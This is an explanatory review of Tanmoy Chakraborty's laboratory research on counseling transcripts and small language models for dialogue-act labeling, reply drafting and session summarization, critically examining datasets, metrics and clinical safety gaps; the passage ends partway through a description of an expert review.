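# Tanmoy Chakraborty's research on mental-health counseling and the safety of language models in health care

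## The laboratory, its aim and its recorded counseling sessions

Tanmoy Chakraborty is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi (IIT Delhi) who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He founded the Laboratory for Computational Social Systems (LCS2), which studies subjects including online misinformation, social networks and, since about 2021, mental-health counseling. According to his IEEE speaker biography, *Tanmoy Chakraborty*, he worked at the similarly named Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi (IIIT-Delhi) from May 2017 to September 2022, then moved to IIT Delhi. Md Shad Akhtar, a computer scientist at IIIT-Delhi, leads LCS2 with him, and the group now describes itself as multi-institute. Their clinical co-authors include Alison Cerezo, a counseling researcher at the University of California,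 Santa Barbara, and Grin Lord of the University of Washington's psychiatry department and the company mpathic.ai.

In *Transforming Mental Health Care with AI and Language Technology*, the abstract of a talk, Chakraborty says that one in six people has a mental-health problem and that there is a severe lack of experts to help them. To address this shortage, the group proposes virtual mental health assistants, software that takes part in counseling conversations or supports the people who hold them.

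Today the obvious basis for such software is a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, which is trained on large amounts of text and can write and answer in ordinary language. An LLM can summarize a session when given the transcript. LCS2 began its counseling work before ChatGPT existed, using smaller models that it trained for one task at a time, and tested LLMs later.

### The program and its stated aim

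*Towards Enhanced Conversational Dynamics for Effective Virtual Therapist-Assistive Counseling* (2025), Aseem Srivastava's doctoral thesis, supervised by Chakraborty and Akhtar, explains how the parts of this research are connected. Software first has to identify what each speaker is doing, such as asking, answering or greeting. It can then condense the session into the notes that counselors have to keep, or draft the therapist's next reply. Srivastava also proposes to judge how the conversation is going by estimating, from the patient's words, how far the patient trusts the therapist.

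Trust here stands in for the therapeutic bond, the working relationship between patient and therapist. Srivastava defines it as the patient's willingness to disclose sensitive matters, and expects it to change during a session. Annotators rated the trust in patients' statements on seven levels, from 1 to 4 in half steps. In one session, a patient torn between a career and settling down argues with an "internal critic", and the rating rises from 1.5 to 3 as the patient starts to push back. Srivastava tested how well 14 language models predicted these ratings. Small models such as BERT and BART tracked changes in trust better than LLMs.

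*Critical behavioral traits foster peer engagement in Online Mental Health Communities* (Srivastava, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines 10,118 posts and 58,279 comments from 21 mental-health forums on Reddit, rather than counseling sessions. Posts that openly asked for help were 18% more likely to receive it than surveys or rants, and clearly written posts drew about twice as much support. These are correlations, and people who write clearly may differ from others in ways that also attract replies.

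Srivastava insists that the systems should be "therapist-assistive rather than patient-facing", that clinical decisions should stay with the therapist, and that developers who set out to replace therapists have the wrong goal. Malhotra, Waheed and colleagues (2021) had earlier suggested in the group's first counseling paper, *Speaker and Time-aware Joint Contextual Learning for Dialogue-act Classification in Counselling Conversations*, that "Therapist-Bots" could help fill the gap by talking with patients, though they warned that complete chatbots are a delicate matter in this field. One prototype in the thesis also chatted directly with 55 volunteers. The aim of assisting professionals is therefore best read as a rule about how people should use the software, because someone could still send a reply drafted for a therapist straight to a patient.

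### How the group made HOPE

The group's early work on one-to-one counseling rests on a single collection of recordings. Its name is HOPE, from "Mental Health cOunselling of PatiEnts".

Researchers can rarely get access to counseling sessions because they contain sensitive personal information. Malhotra and colleagues instead found public counseling videos on YouTube. They transcribed the videos with Otter, a speech-recognition service, and corrected the errors. They also gave the patients and therapists in their examples invented names. They collected 212 sessions, each between two people, covering cognitive-behavioral therapy (which works on habits of thought and behavior), child therapy, family therapy and other kinds. The transcripts include only words, so they leave out details such as a long silence or a shaking voice.

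The group labelled each utterance in these transcripts. An utterance is everything one person says before the other speaks, whether it is two words or a long story. HOPE has 12,854 utterances, 6,472 from therapists and 6,382 from patients, or about 60 per session.

The length of the turns is less clear. Malhotra and colleagues give averages of 103 words for patients and 124 for therapists, which would be very long for conversation. But Bredgaard, Trinhammer and Bassignana (2025), in *The Language of Attachment*, extracted the patients' speech from the same 212 transcripts and got 132,942 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 21 for each of the 6,382 patient utterances, so the figure of 103 words isn't reliable. The original averages may count characters, since 103 characters of English come to roughly 20 words.

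### Twelve things an utterance can do

A dialogue act is the function of an utterance in a conversation, which can differ from its literal meaning. For example, a therapist who replies "Your family thinks you have a drinking problem?" is repeating what the patient has just said to get the patient to say more.

Malhotra and colleagues settled on twelve dialogue acts after consulting therapists and counseling experts. Four of the acts initiate an exchange, five respond, and three are general. The table gives their counts by speaker.

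| Group | Dialogue act | When it applies | Therapists | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Information request | A question that opens a new topic | 2,044 | 33 |
| Initiating | Clarification request | A question that goes deeper into the current topic | 1,010 | 98 |
| Initiating | Yes/no question | A question that needs only a yes or no | 911 | 18 |
| Initiating | Opinion request | A question about what the other person thinks or feels | 228 | 4 |
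| Responsive | Information delivery | Facts about oneself | 500 | 2,598 |
| Responsive | Clarification delivery | More detail on the current topic | 108 | 952 |
| Responsive | Opinion delivery | A view of one's own | 51 | 269 |
| Responsive | Positive answer | A simple yes | 12 | 376 |
| Responsive | Negative answer | A simple no | 7 | 364 |
| General | Greeting | Hellos and replies to them | 278 | 204 |
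| General | Acknowledgment | A sign of agreement or attention | 172 | 767 |
| General | General chit-chat | Anything that fits no other label | 1,151 | 699 |

Malhotra and colleagues illustrate the labels with a patient they call Jackie. The therapist asks how she is, and Jackie asks the same in return (both greetings). The therapist mentions that Jackie has signed a release allowing the therapist to talk to her mother, and asks what is going on (information request). Jackie says her family thinks she has a drinking problem (information delivery). The therapist repeats this as a question (clarification request), and Jackie explains that she was drunk when they came to take her to her bridal shower (clarification delivery). The therapist asks whether they had asked her to come to the agency (clarification request). Jackie says they had, and that she agreed because she does not want them to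 hate her (clarification delivery).

The therapist's turn about the release in this exchange contains a thank-you, a statement and a question, but the annotators gave it one label, which leaves out some of that information. Malhotra and colleagues had them label only the main act of each utterance because, they say, utterances with several acts are rare in their data.

Therapists produced 4,193 of the 4,346 initiating utterances, about 96%. Patients made 2,598 information deliveries to the therapists' 500. Knowing who is speaking is therefore enough to rule out several labels with fair confidence, and Malhotra and colleagues built that knowledge into SPARTA, the model they trained to assign the labels. Paired labels do not always occur together. An information request often leads to an information delivery, but sometimes to an acknowledgment or chit-chat, and patients also volunteer information.

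HOPE's twelve labels describe questions and answers well but capture less of the therapy itself. None is specifically for reassuring a patient, giving advice or reflecting a patient's feelings back, all of which are ordinary parts of a counselor's work. General chit-chat, which is partly a category for leftovers, covers 1,151 therapist utterances, more than one in six. The group later added labels for therapeutic roles in MEMO, its extension of HOPE for summaries. Malhotra and colleagues also tried labelling emotion on part of the data. About 70% of patient utterances were labelled negative and about 90% of therapist utterances neutral, and they dropped the idea because the classes were so unbalanced.

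### How far the annotators agreed, and how to score a model

Three linguists labelled the dataset. They first practiced on a sample and discussed every label, with an expert therapist as moderator. After a couple of rounds, they moved on to the whole dataset.

Labels like these are only useful if different people would choose the same ones. Researchers check this by measuring inter-annotator agreement, here with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck would produce:

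κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 utterances as either "question" or "other" and agree on 80. If they would have agreed on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Cohen's kappa for HOPE is 0.7234, in the range that researchers conventionally call "substantial". If each annotator used the twelve labels in about the proportions of the table, chance agreement would be about 13%, and a kappa of 0.72 would mean that two annotators chose the same label roughly three times in four. This conversion is rough, partly because Cohen's kappa compares two people, and Malhotra and colleagues give one number for three without explaining how they combined the pairs. Still, trained linguists disagreed on a fair share of HOPE's utterances, which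 is useful to remember when a model gets the "wrong" label.

Agreement between annotators was higher in the Reddit study, where Srivastava and colleagues report a kappa of 0.963 for the intent of a post. Annotators in that study chose among four options, and a whole post gives an annotator more information than a short reply such as "Yeah, pretty much."

The group mostly uses macro-F1 to score a model against the annotators' labels. For a single label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that were right, and recall is the share of the true cases the model found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

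On HOPE, a useless model that labeled every utterance an information delivery would be right 24% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.39 on that label and zero on the other eleven, so its macro-F1 would be about 0.03.

### What public videos can support

The biggest open question about HOPE is how much of it is real therapy. In 2021 Malhotra and colleagues described their material only as publicly available, pre-recorded counseling videos. Four years later, Srivastava added that a "substantial proportion" are mock or demonstration sessions that licensed professionals made for training, teaching or public outreach. Neither account gives a count, so readers cannot tell how many of the 212 sessions are staged. Srivastava therefore overstates the evidence in the closing chapter by describing the trust ratings as coming from "real counseling dialogues".

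Using actors as patients probably does limited harm to the labeling of dialogue acts, since a question can be labeled as a question even if an actor answers it. The problem is much worse for the trust ratings, because someone playing a patient opens up when the scene calls for it, so a rising rating may reflect the script.

The choice of videos is also a concern. Srivastava reports that the group chose them for coherent conversation, clear therapeutic structure and accepted technique. HOPE therefore presumably has few sessions that stall or go badly, and a counselor might want help with those. Even a genuine patient may hold things back in a session that will be posted on YouTube.

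The limited evidence on whether such data carries over to private therapy is not encouraging. Bredgaard and colleagues gave language models extra training on HOPE's patient speech and two other public datasets, then had them classify patients' attachment styles (lasting patterns in how people relate to others) in transcripts of actual therapy in New York. The extra training did not help. However, HOPE made up less than a quarter of the added text, and the researchers suspect the other two datasets were a poor match, so this is weak evidence against HOPE itself.

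Other researchers have since assembled larger collections. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) uses 1,610 real sessions from Alexander Street, a library of counseling materials, though they come from only 37 clients. *MOCC-R1* (2026) uses 482 sessions from YouTube and Alexander Street, with 265 clients. It includes only counselors whose credentials could be verified, a check that would also have been possible for HOPE.

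HOPE remains useful because public therapy transcripts are scarce. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (2024), a study of how LLMs behave as therapists, used it to test whether findings from one style of counseling held up across a wider mix. To judge quality, the study used a different dataset, which sorts 259 conversations into 155 good ones and 104 poor ones. A model trained on HOPE's dialogue-act labels can learn what therapists tend to do next, but not whether it is good counseling, because the labels don't rate quality.

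Outside researchers seem able to get the full dataset, although Malhotra and colleagues wrote in the 2021 paper that they had released "a subset" of the data. The page for the code and data, LCS2's *SPARTA*, refers to a complete dataset, which researchers can request by filling out an agreement form and sending an email. Bredgaard and colleagues worked with all 212 transcripts.

Most of the therapists and patients in HOPE are in the United States. Malhotra and colleagues warn that their model may perform differently on people from elsewhere, and make no diagnostic claims for it. The warning is relevant to the laboratory's own work because the laboratory is in Delhi and later proposed SAHAY, a suicide-prevention system for India.

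## Recognizing intent and generating replies

LCS2 trained two systems on HOPE's labeled transcripts. SPARTA assigns one of the twelve dialogue acts to each utterance, and READER drafts the next reply. Both predate current LLMs. SPARTA uses RoBERTa and READER uses GPT-2, two language models from 2019 that are far smaller than today's. The systems are easier to analyze than an LLM, and READER's results raise the question of how to judge whether a drafted reply is good, which applies equally to newer models.

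### How SPARTA labels an utterance

Short utterances are often ambiguous. "Yeah" can answer a yes/no question, acknowledge a remark or begin an explanation. A model needs information about who is speaking and what came before to tell these uses apart. Malhotra and colleagues designed SPARTA, the "speaker and time-aware contextual transformer", to use both.

SPARTA first uses two copies of RoBERTa to turn each utterance into two vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Malhotra and colleagues further trained one copy to predict dialogue acts and the other to tell therapists from patients, so that the second copy's vectors for the two speakers fall into separate groups. Separating the speakers helps because therapists ask nearly all the questions in HOPE.

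SPARTA then adds the nearby conversation. It keeps a sliding window of the last few utterances and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. An attention mechanism scores how relevant each utterance in the window is to the current one, turns the scores into weights and blends the vectors accordingly. Malhotra and colleagues expected recent utterances to matter more than distant ones, so they added a term for position:

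L = softmax(qKᵀ / D) V, where Dᵢ = 1/i for i = 1, …, k

Here q stands for the current utterance, and K and V stand for the k utterances in the window. The product qKᵀ is the list of relevance scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing a score by 1/i multiplies it by i, so the formula doubles the score of utterance 2 and quadruples the score of utterance 4.

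Suppose the window holds four utterances, each with a score of 1. The scores become 1, 2, 3 and 4, giving weights of about 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. Malhotra and colleagues don't say whether i counts from the oldest utterance or the newest, and neither does Srivastava, who repeats the formula in the thesis. Malhotra and colleagues want to favor recent utterances, so i must count from the oldest. Otherwise the oldest utterance would get the most weight.

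Even with the right numbering, the formula favors recent utterances only when the scores are positive. If all four scores were −1, they would become −1, −2, −3 and −4, and the oldest utterance would get the weight of 0.64. The formula exaggerates the scores of recent utterances in both directions, so a relevant one counts for more and an irrelevant one for less.

Alongside the window, SPARTA runs a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that updates a running summary after every utterance. Malhotra and colleagues included it because speakers sometimes return to a topic from the start of the session that is no longer in the window. SPARTA computes the window and the running summary separately for each copy of RoBERTa, then joins the resulting vectors end to end and passes them to a final layer, which gives a probability for each of the twelve acts. Since SPARTA uses only what the speakers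 have already said, it could in principle label a session as it happens.

### SPARTA's accuracy and errors

Malhotra and colleagues held back 2,241 utterances, about a fifth of HOPE, for testing. The strongest earlier system they tried was CASA, which considers the whole conversation but not who is speaking. The table also includes versions of SPARTA with a part removed or replaced, and gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

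| Model | Information it uses | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | Current utterance | 52.97% | 43.97 |
| CASA | Current utterance, whole session | 58.46% | 51.65 |
| SPARTA without speaker information | Current utterance, whole session, window | 59.08% | 53.73 |
| SPARTA with standard attention | Current utterance, whole session, window, speaker | 63.45% | 58.16 |
| Full SPARTA | Current utterance, whole session, window, speaker | 64.75% | 60.29 |

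Speaker information makes the biggest difference, raising macro-F1 by 6.6 points, but only in combination with the window. In a version of SPARTA without the window, adding speaker information raised macro-F1 from 51.83 to just 52.22. A plausible but speculative explanation is that knowing who spoke helps most when the model also has access to what that person was responding to.

The time-aware formula contributes less. It beats standard attention by 2.1 points, or by 1.7 when Malhotra and colleagues averaged over three different splits of the data. They found that SPARTA's improvement over CASA was statistically significant, but they report no significance test against standard attention. The formula, the most original part of the design, therefore probably helps, but its benefit is not well established.

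SPARTA's 65% accuracy is better than it sounds. HOPE's annotators probably agreed on only about three in four labels, so people would also disagree about some of the utterances counted as SPARTA's errors.

SPARTA's main error was labeling opinion deliveries as information deliveries. It mislabeled 43% of them this way and got 45% right, though these percentages are rough because the test set has only 56 opinion deliveries. The two categories are also hard to tell apart. Malhotra and colleagues give "I do not like my present job, I am fed up with my boss" as an example of information, but many people would call it an opinion. SPARTA also labeled 28% of acknowledgments as information deliveries and 26% of yes/no questions as information requests. It found fewer than half of the clarification deliveries, although it was right 90% of the time when it used that label.

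About one label in three is wrong, or roughly 21 mistakes in a typical session of 60 utterances. If the mistakes fell at random, the chance of getting five labels in a row right would be about 11%. Many of the mistakes would do little harm, since confusing two kinds of question hardly changes the meaning of a session. Others could matter to software that acts on the labels. In one test session, a patient with a drinking problem says "Oh, I should stop." The annotators labeled this an opinion, and SPARTA gave it the same label, but CASA labeled it information. Software that grouped such a remark with facts about the patient's life could miss that the patient is considering a change.

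More accurate labeling would still not identify patients in danger, because none of the labels indicate risk. A patient who reveals a plan for suicide is labeled as delivering information, just like a patient who mentions working in a paper factory.

### How READER drafts a reply

*Response-act Guided Reinforced Dialogue Generation for Mental Health Counseling* (Srivastava, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) presents READER, which predicts which dialogue act should come next and generates a reply to fit it, whereas SPARTA labels what someone has already said. The paper's example is Jackie, the patient who was drunk when her family came to take her to her bridal shower. After her explanation, READER predicts an information request and writes, "Looks like you feel bad about this. Can you tell more about your family?"

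READER gives GPT-2 the recent utterances together with their dialogue acts. Srivastava and colleagues added three output parts, or "heads", to the model. The response-act head predicts the next dialogue act, the language head writes the reply, and the value head calculates a reward, a number that tells the training process how good the reply was:

Reward = λ₁R + λ₂B + λ₃ρ − λ₄RE

The λs are weights that the researchers tuned. The other terms are:

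- R is ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences two texts share, in this case READER's reply and a reply from the original GPT-2.
- B is BERTScore, which compares the two replies by the meanings of their words, so "sad" and "unhappy" count as close.
- ρ is a score for the intended dialogue act, calculated with SPARTA.
- RE is relative entropy, which measures how far READER's probabilities have moved from those of the original GPT-2. If READER is twice as likely as GPT-2 to produce some reply, that reply contributes ln 2, or about 0.69.

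The relative-entropy penalty keeps the model close to GPT-2, which already writes fluent English. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for matching words could more easily learn to produce strings of likely words instead of sensible sentences.

READER is trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. READER writes a reply, the value head computes the reward, and PPO adjusts the model to make high-reward replies more likely. PPO also limits how much the model can gain from changing a reply's probability in a single update, so one reply that happens to score well can't change the model too much.

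In the introduction to the thesis, Srivastava calls this reinforcement learning with human feedback, the method developers use to train chatbots on people's ratings. That is misleading, because all four terms of READER's reward are computed automatically. A human rater could mark down a cruel or dangerous reply, but none of these terms directly penalizes one. The dialogue-act term also depends on SPARTA, which mislabels about a third of real utterances, so it will sometimes reward a reply for the wrong act.

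### What READER's scores measure

Srivastava and colleagues compared READER with several older systems, including plain GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a model based on GPT-2 and trained on conversations. They scored each system's replies against the recorded ones with ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR, a measure of word overlap that accepts synonyms. They then asked ten linguists, who did not know which system had produced which reply, to rate 50 replies from each of the three systems on a scale of 1 to 5.

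| Measure | DialoGPT | GPT-2 | READER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 (single words) | 15.72 | 14.98 | 16.15 |
| BERTScore | 0.760 | 0.745 | 0.767 |
| METEOR | 0.202 | 0.175 | 0.210 |
| Relevance (people) | 2.11 | 2.70 | 2.85 |
| Consistency (people) | 2.42 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| Fluency (people) | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.05 |
| Coherence (people) | 2.30 | 2.44 | 2.95 |

READER scores best in every row, mostly by small margins, and its clearest advantage is in coherence. Removing the response-act head lowers ROUGE-1 F1 modestly, from 16.15 to 15.78.

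Some of READER's gain on the automatic metrics may come from training on them, since its reward includes ROUGE and BERTScore, although the reward uses them to compare READER's replies with GPT-2's. Removing ROUGE from the reward lowered ROUGE-1 F1 to 14.65, while removing the dialogue-act term lowered it only to 15.43. METEOR is not in the reward, so READER's small lead on that metric is better evidence of improvement.

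DialoGPT beats GPT-2 on all three automatic scores in the table, but people rated it lower on all four of the human measures. Choosing between the two by the automatic scores alone would therefore have meant picking the system that people liked less.

In one of the examples that Srivastava and colleagues print, READER had to predict a patient's turn, "My anxiety is really bad". The scores therefore seem to cover both patients' and therapists' replies, but only therapists' replies matter for a tool that drafts replies for therapists.

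Srivastava and colleagues worked with a mental-health company to run an A/B test, which compares versions of a product among its users. They say the company confirmed the model's usefulness and agreed to commercialize it. They withheld the test results, which may be the most useful evidence, to protect the company's privacy.

### Is a similar reply a safe or helpful one?

A therapist can usually respond well in many ways, but the recording contains only one, so a good reply can score badly. Suppose the recorded therapist asks, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The reply "Have you had thoughts of ending your life?" means the same thing, but its ROUGE-1 F1 is only about 0.14 because the two share just the word "you". "You are not thinking about killing yourself" would score 0.92, though it tells the patient what to think and closes the subject. BERTScore should score the rephrased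 question more fairly, but it cannot detect that the denial is dangerous.

Matching the dialogue act does not solve this either. In one of READER's test cases, a student who hopes to get into law school reports getting mostly A's and B's. In the recorded dialogue, the therapist remarks on the good grades and asks what the student has discovered. READER generates, "What classes are you not getting A's and B's in?" Both replies are clarification requests, but the therapist's builds on the student's success while READER's focuses on the weaker grades.

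A more serious case is a conversation in which READER wrote both sides. The client says, "I guess I just don't know why I should keep living like this." The therapist says "You're fine" at one point and never asks about suicide. Srivastava presents this conversation as an example of READER following the context.

The human raters were linguists, not clinicians, and they scored four qualities of language and content rather than safety or benefit to the patient. One of these qualities, relevance, depends partly on the recorded reply. Similarity scores can show that a model has learned the topics and manner of counseling, but not that its replies are safe or helpful, especially since HOPE doesn't record whether the original replies were good. Srivastava acknowledges part of this problem, noting that evaluators of a later model sometimes preferred its replies to the recorded ones.

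ROUGE scores also depend heavily on the set-up. The thesis gives READER's ROUGE-1 recall on HOPE as 43.93 in one chapter and 10.85 in the next, so scores from different tables should not be compared.

Other researchers have moved toward more direct tests. *DiaCBT* (2025), a study of cognitive-behavioral counseling, argues for judging whole conversations instead of comparing single replies with fixed references. It uses an LLM to play the client, because letting real clients talk to an untested system would be risky, and scores the results on a scale designed for human therapists. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) recruited three therapists, citing the unreliability of automatic scores and LLM judges. *CARE-MH* (2026), a framework for comparing mental-health LLMs, includes a rubric that rates empathy and toxicity and checks whether a reply gives medical advice. None of these methods proves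 that a system helps patients, but a rubric that covers toxicity can catch harm that word overlap would miss.

### EmpRes and comparisons with newer models

The group's next reply model, EmpRes, is designed to move clients toward more positive feelings. It first labels each utterance as positive or negative. It then uses COMET, a model of everyday common sense, to predict what people are likely to feel or want in the situation. If the client sounds negative, EmpRes uses predictions of how other people would react and what they would want for the client; if the client sounds positive, it uses predictions of the client's own feelings and aims. GPT-2 then writes the reply using these predictions. Srivastava tested EmpRes as a chatbot with 55 volunteers, of whom 91% found it effective, 80% were satisfied, and 20% noticed possible hallucinations (invented content). The study had no comparison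 group and measured impressions rather than changes in symptoms. In an expert evaluation with a licensed clinical psychologist, the replies scored only 2.70 out of 5 for positive impact and 2.60 for therapeutic appropriateness. Srivastava names suicidal thoughts as a case that EmpRes needs to handle better.

Srivastava also compared EmpRes with ChatGPT by having fifteen linguists rate 70 replies. EmpRes scored higher for relevance (3.18 to 2.13) and consistency (2.79 to 1.89), while ChatGPT scored slightly higher for fluency. ChatGPT's printed replies give general advice, such as finding "healthier coping mechanisms", which may explain its low relevance score. Better instructions might have made its replies more like a therapist's. Srivastava finished the thesis in September 2025, and LLMs have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones.

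The published comparisons for SPARTA and READER are older still, and the 2025 thesis reprints the original results without adding newer models. Srivastava argues that separate parts give developers more control than a single LLM, and that added knowledge has less effect in larger models. The group's finding that small models tracked trust better than LLMs offers some support, but it concerns a different task.

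Like READER, *CounselTraj* (2026) chooses dialogue acts before the words. It plans whole sequences of these acts to create synthetic counseling conversations. Its evaluation covers single replies and complete sessions, and the criteria for sessions include safety, boundaries, empathy and progress.

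## Summarizing sessions and measuring their quality

Besides READER, which drafts what a therapist might say during a session, LCS2 has built systems that write the notes a therapist keeps afterward. A therapist who sees a patient again weeks later, or takes over from a colleague, relies on these notes for the patient's main problem, symptoms, treatment and level of risk. But taking notes during the session draws attention away from the patient.

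Mistakes in notes can do harm because the next reader usually has no recording to check. If a note leaves out a patient's suicidal thoughts, the next therapist may not ask about them. An invented symptom could lead to the wrong treatment.

Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Counseling Summarization using Mental Health Knowledge Guided Utterance Filtering*, print two machine-written summaries of one session. The summary from T5, a general-purpose language model, describes a tired patient who had recently lost three pounds. It omits that a counselor had sent the patient in for fear of self-harm, that the patient's father had died by suicide and that a sister had attempted it. The summary from ConSum, the group's own system, includes all three facts but contradicts itself, first stating that the patient has neither depression nor anxiety and later giving a diagnosis of both.

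### The labels in MEMO

To train ConSum, Srivastava and colleagues extended HOPE into a new dataset, MEMO. They added a reference summary for each of the 212 sessions and gave every utterance one of four labels. Three labels mark counseling components, which belong in a summary, and the fourth marks filler.

| Label | What it covers | Example | Utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom and history | Information for assessing the patient's condition | "This has been the first time I have experienced mood swings" | About 2,600 |
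| Patient discovery | Talk that helps patients open up and untangle their thoughts | "Any drug or alcohol use?" | About 6,100 |
| Reflecting | Patients' stories, and therapists' efforts to understand them | "It's been bothering you for a few weeks" | About 1,400 |
| Discussion filler | Pleasantries, "ummm" and repeated agreement | "Yeah. Yeah" | About 2,700 |

HOPE's dialogue acts describe the form of an utterance, while MEMO's labels describe its role in therapy. The question about drugs and alcohol would be a yes/no question in HOPE. Its label in MEMO is debatable, since many clinicians would count substance use as history. The patient discovery label also covers nearly half of the dataset, so it does little to narrow down what a summary should include.

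### How ConSum writes a summary

ConSum selects and labels utterances before it writes a summary. When a patient says, "Ever since I moved into the apartment I have been feeling anxious," ConSum first uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn the utterance into a vector. Three modules then process it separately.

The first module compares the utterance with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), nine standard questions that screen for depression. They cover loss of interest, low mood, sleep, energy, appetite, self-worth, concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. For each question, ConSum has a list of related terms, and it uses BERTScore to calculate how close the utterance is to each list in meaning. This gives nine scores between 0 and 1, which it adds together:

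ψ = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉

An utterance with a total score of 6 or less is flagged as irrelevant. If the line about the apartment scored 0.7 on every question, its total would be 6.3 and it would not be flagged.

The second module flags filler such as "Right" and lets the line about the apartment through. The third module uses a GRU and attention to predict which counseling component the utterance belongs to, based on the session so far. The correct component for the apartment line is symptom and history.

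ConSum then attaches the predicted label to the utterance, drops the material the filters reject, and passes the rest to a version of T5 trained on MEMO's reference summaries. T5 might turn this utterance into "The patient has felt anxious since moving into the apartment."

It isn't clear exactly what the filters reject. Srivastava and colleagues describe the first two modules as if each could remove an utterance, but they combine them with this formula:

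F = (σ ∩ τ)′

F marks the utterances that ConSum keeps, and σ is 1 when an utterance fails the PHQ-9 comparison. The paper doesn't define the values of τ, the filler module's output. If τ is 1 for filler, the formula removes an utterance only when both modules flag it. The opposite convention would make ConSum keep all the filler and discard substantive remarks, which can't be the intent. So the formula probably describes a filter that removes fewer utterances than the one described in the text.

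### ConSum's results

Srivastava and colleagues compared ConSum with five earlier systems on 39 test sessions. The table includes the three strongest. "PLM" uses DialoGPT to divide a conversation by topic and BART to summarize it. Pegasus was designed for summarization. ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. BLEURT is a trained model that scores similarity in meaning and can give negative values. QuestEval generates questions and answers from the texts to check whether their content matches.

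| Measure | PLM | Pegasus | T5 | ConSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 34.24 | 29.71 | 31.44 | 45.36 |
| ROUGE-2 | 11.19 | 7.77 | 5.63 | 15.71 |
| ROUGE-L | 33.35 | 27.57 | 27.38 | 24.75 |
| BLEURT | −0.868 | −0.613 | −0.566 | 0.341 |
| QuestEval | 24.34 | 36.80 | 33.55 | 25.42 |

ConSum has a large lead on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BLEURT, but it came fourth of the six systems on QuestEval, the measure that comes closest to checking facts. That is a poor result for a tool that writes clinical notes, and Srivastava and colleagues don't discuss it. Human raters did prefer ConSum to T5, giving it 3.37 out of 5 for relevance against 2.99, and 3.22 for factual consistency against 3.05.

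In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of ConSum to see how much each one contributed. The simplest part, the module that removes filler, seems to contribute the most. T5 alone scored 31.44 on ROUGE-1, and T5 with only the filler module scored 39.67, so removing filler seems to account for about 8 of the 14 points that ConSum gained over T5. Adding the component labels raised the score to just 40.42, and adding the PHQ-9 filter as well brought it to 45.36.

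Srivastava and colleagues also tried leaving out one component at a time. ROUGE-1 fell to 42.01 without reflecting, 39.77 without symptom and history, and 36.87 without patient discovery. But leaving out patient discovery raised the QuestEval score from 25.42 to 33.38, so whether it is better to include all three components depends on the measure.

### Measuring whether a summary covers the right material

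Srivastava and colleagues thought that standard scores paid too little attention to clinical content, so they proposed a measure of their own, Mental Health Information Capture (MHIC). For each counseling component c, it compares the summary directly with the transcript:

MHIC(c) = ROUGE-1(summary, all utterances that the classifier labels c)

A summary gets a high MHIC for symptom and history if it shares many words with the utterances under that label. ConSum's summaries overlapped more with all three components than T5's did, and they covered symptom and history especially well.

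MHIC has the advantage of needing no reference summary, but its scores depend on the length of the session. If the symptom utterances in a session total 900 words, a 100-word summary made up entirely of words from them would have a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.11, giving an F1 of just 0.20. MHIC is therefore useful for comparing two summaries of the same session, but not for judging whether either is complete. It also takes its labels from the same classifier that ConSum uses to prepare its input, which may favor ConSum. Like any ROUGE score, it can miss a reversed meaning.

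### What a depression questionnaire may miss

HOPE's sessions are not limited to depression, and none of the nine PHQ-9 questions covers panic, drinking, trauma or family conflict. Jackie's explanation that she was drunk when her family came for her is central to her session, but it doesn't resemble any of the questions. T5 receives only what the filter keeps, so if the filter removed her explanation, T5 could not include it in the summary.

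Adding up the nine scores may cause problems even for symptoms that the PHQ-9 covers. Suppose a remark about suicide scores 1.0 on the question about self-harm and 0.6 on the other eight. Its total of 5.8 would get it flagged, while a vague remark that scored 0.7 on all nine questions would pass with 6.3. Using each utterance's highest score instead of the total would avoid this problem.

Srivastava and colleagues call the PHQ-9 one example of the knowledge that such a filter could use. They acknowledge that it covers only depressive symptoms and suggest that the method would also work with other questionnaires, such as the GAD-7 for anxiety. This is a reasonable defense of the method, although the version of ConSum they tested uses only the PHQ-9. The filter clearly raises the average score on MEMO, but they don't report separate results for sessions about problems other than depression,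 where it is most likely to do damage.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested ConSum on Chinese medical conversations, which they had translated into English with Google Translate. T5 scored 71.67 on ROUGE-1 and ConSum scored 37.13. They take this as evidence that ConSum is specialized for counseling. It is also evidence that its modules can remove or distort a great deal when the subject changes. The loss would probably be smaller for a session about anxiety, which has more in common with depression than physical illness does.

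### The review at mpathic.ai

Three experts at mpathic.ai, a company that analyzes conversations, reviewed ConSum for clinical use: a psychologist, a clinical social worker and a counselor with a doctorate. The review used six criteria from a published framework for judging whether health-care interventions are acceptable:

- affective attitude, the expert's general feeling about the summary;
- burden, the effort needed to understand it;
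- ethicality, its fit with professional ethics;
- coherence, how well the expert understood it;
- opportunity cost, the pros and cons of using it;
- perceived effectiveness, how well the expert expects it to work in practice.

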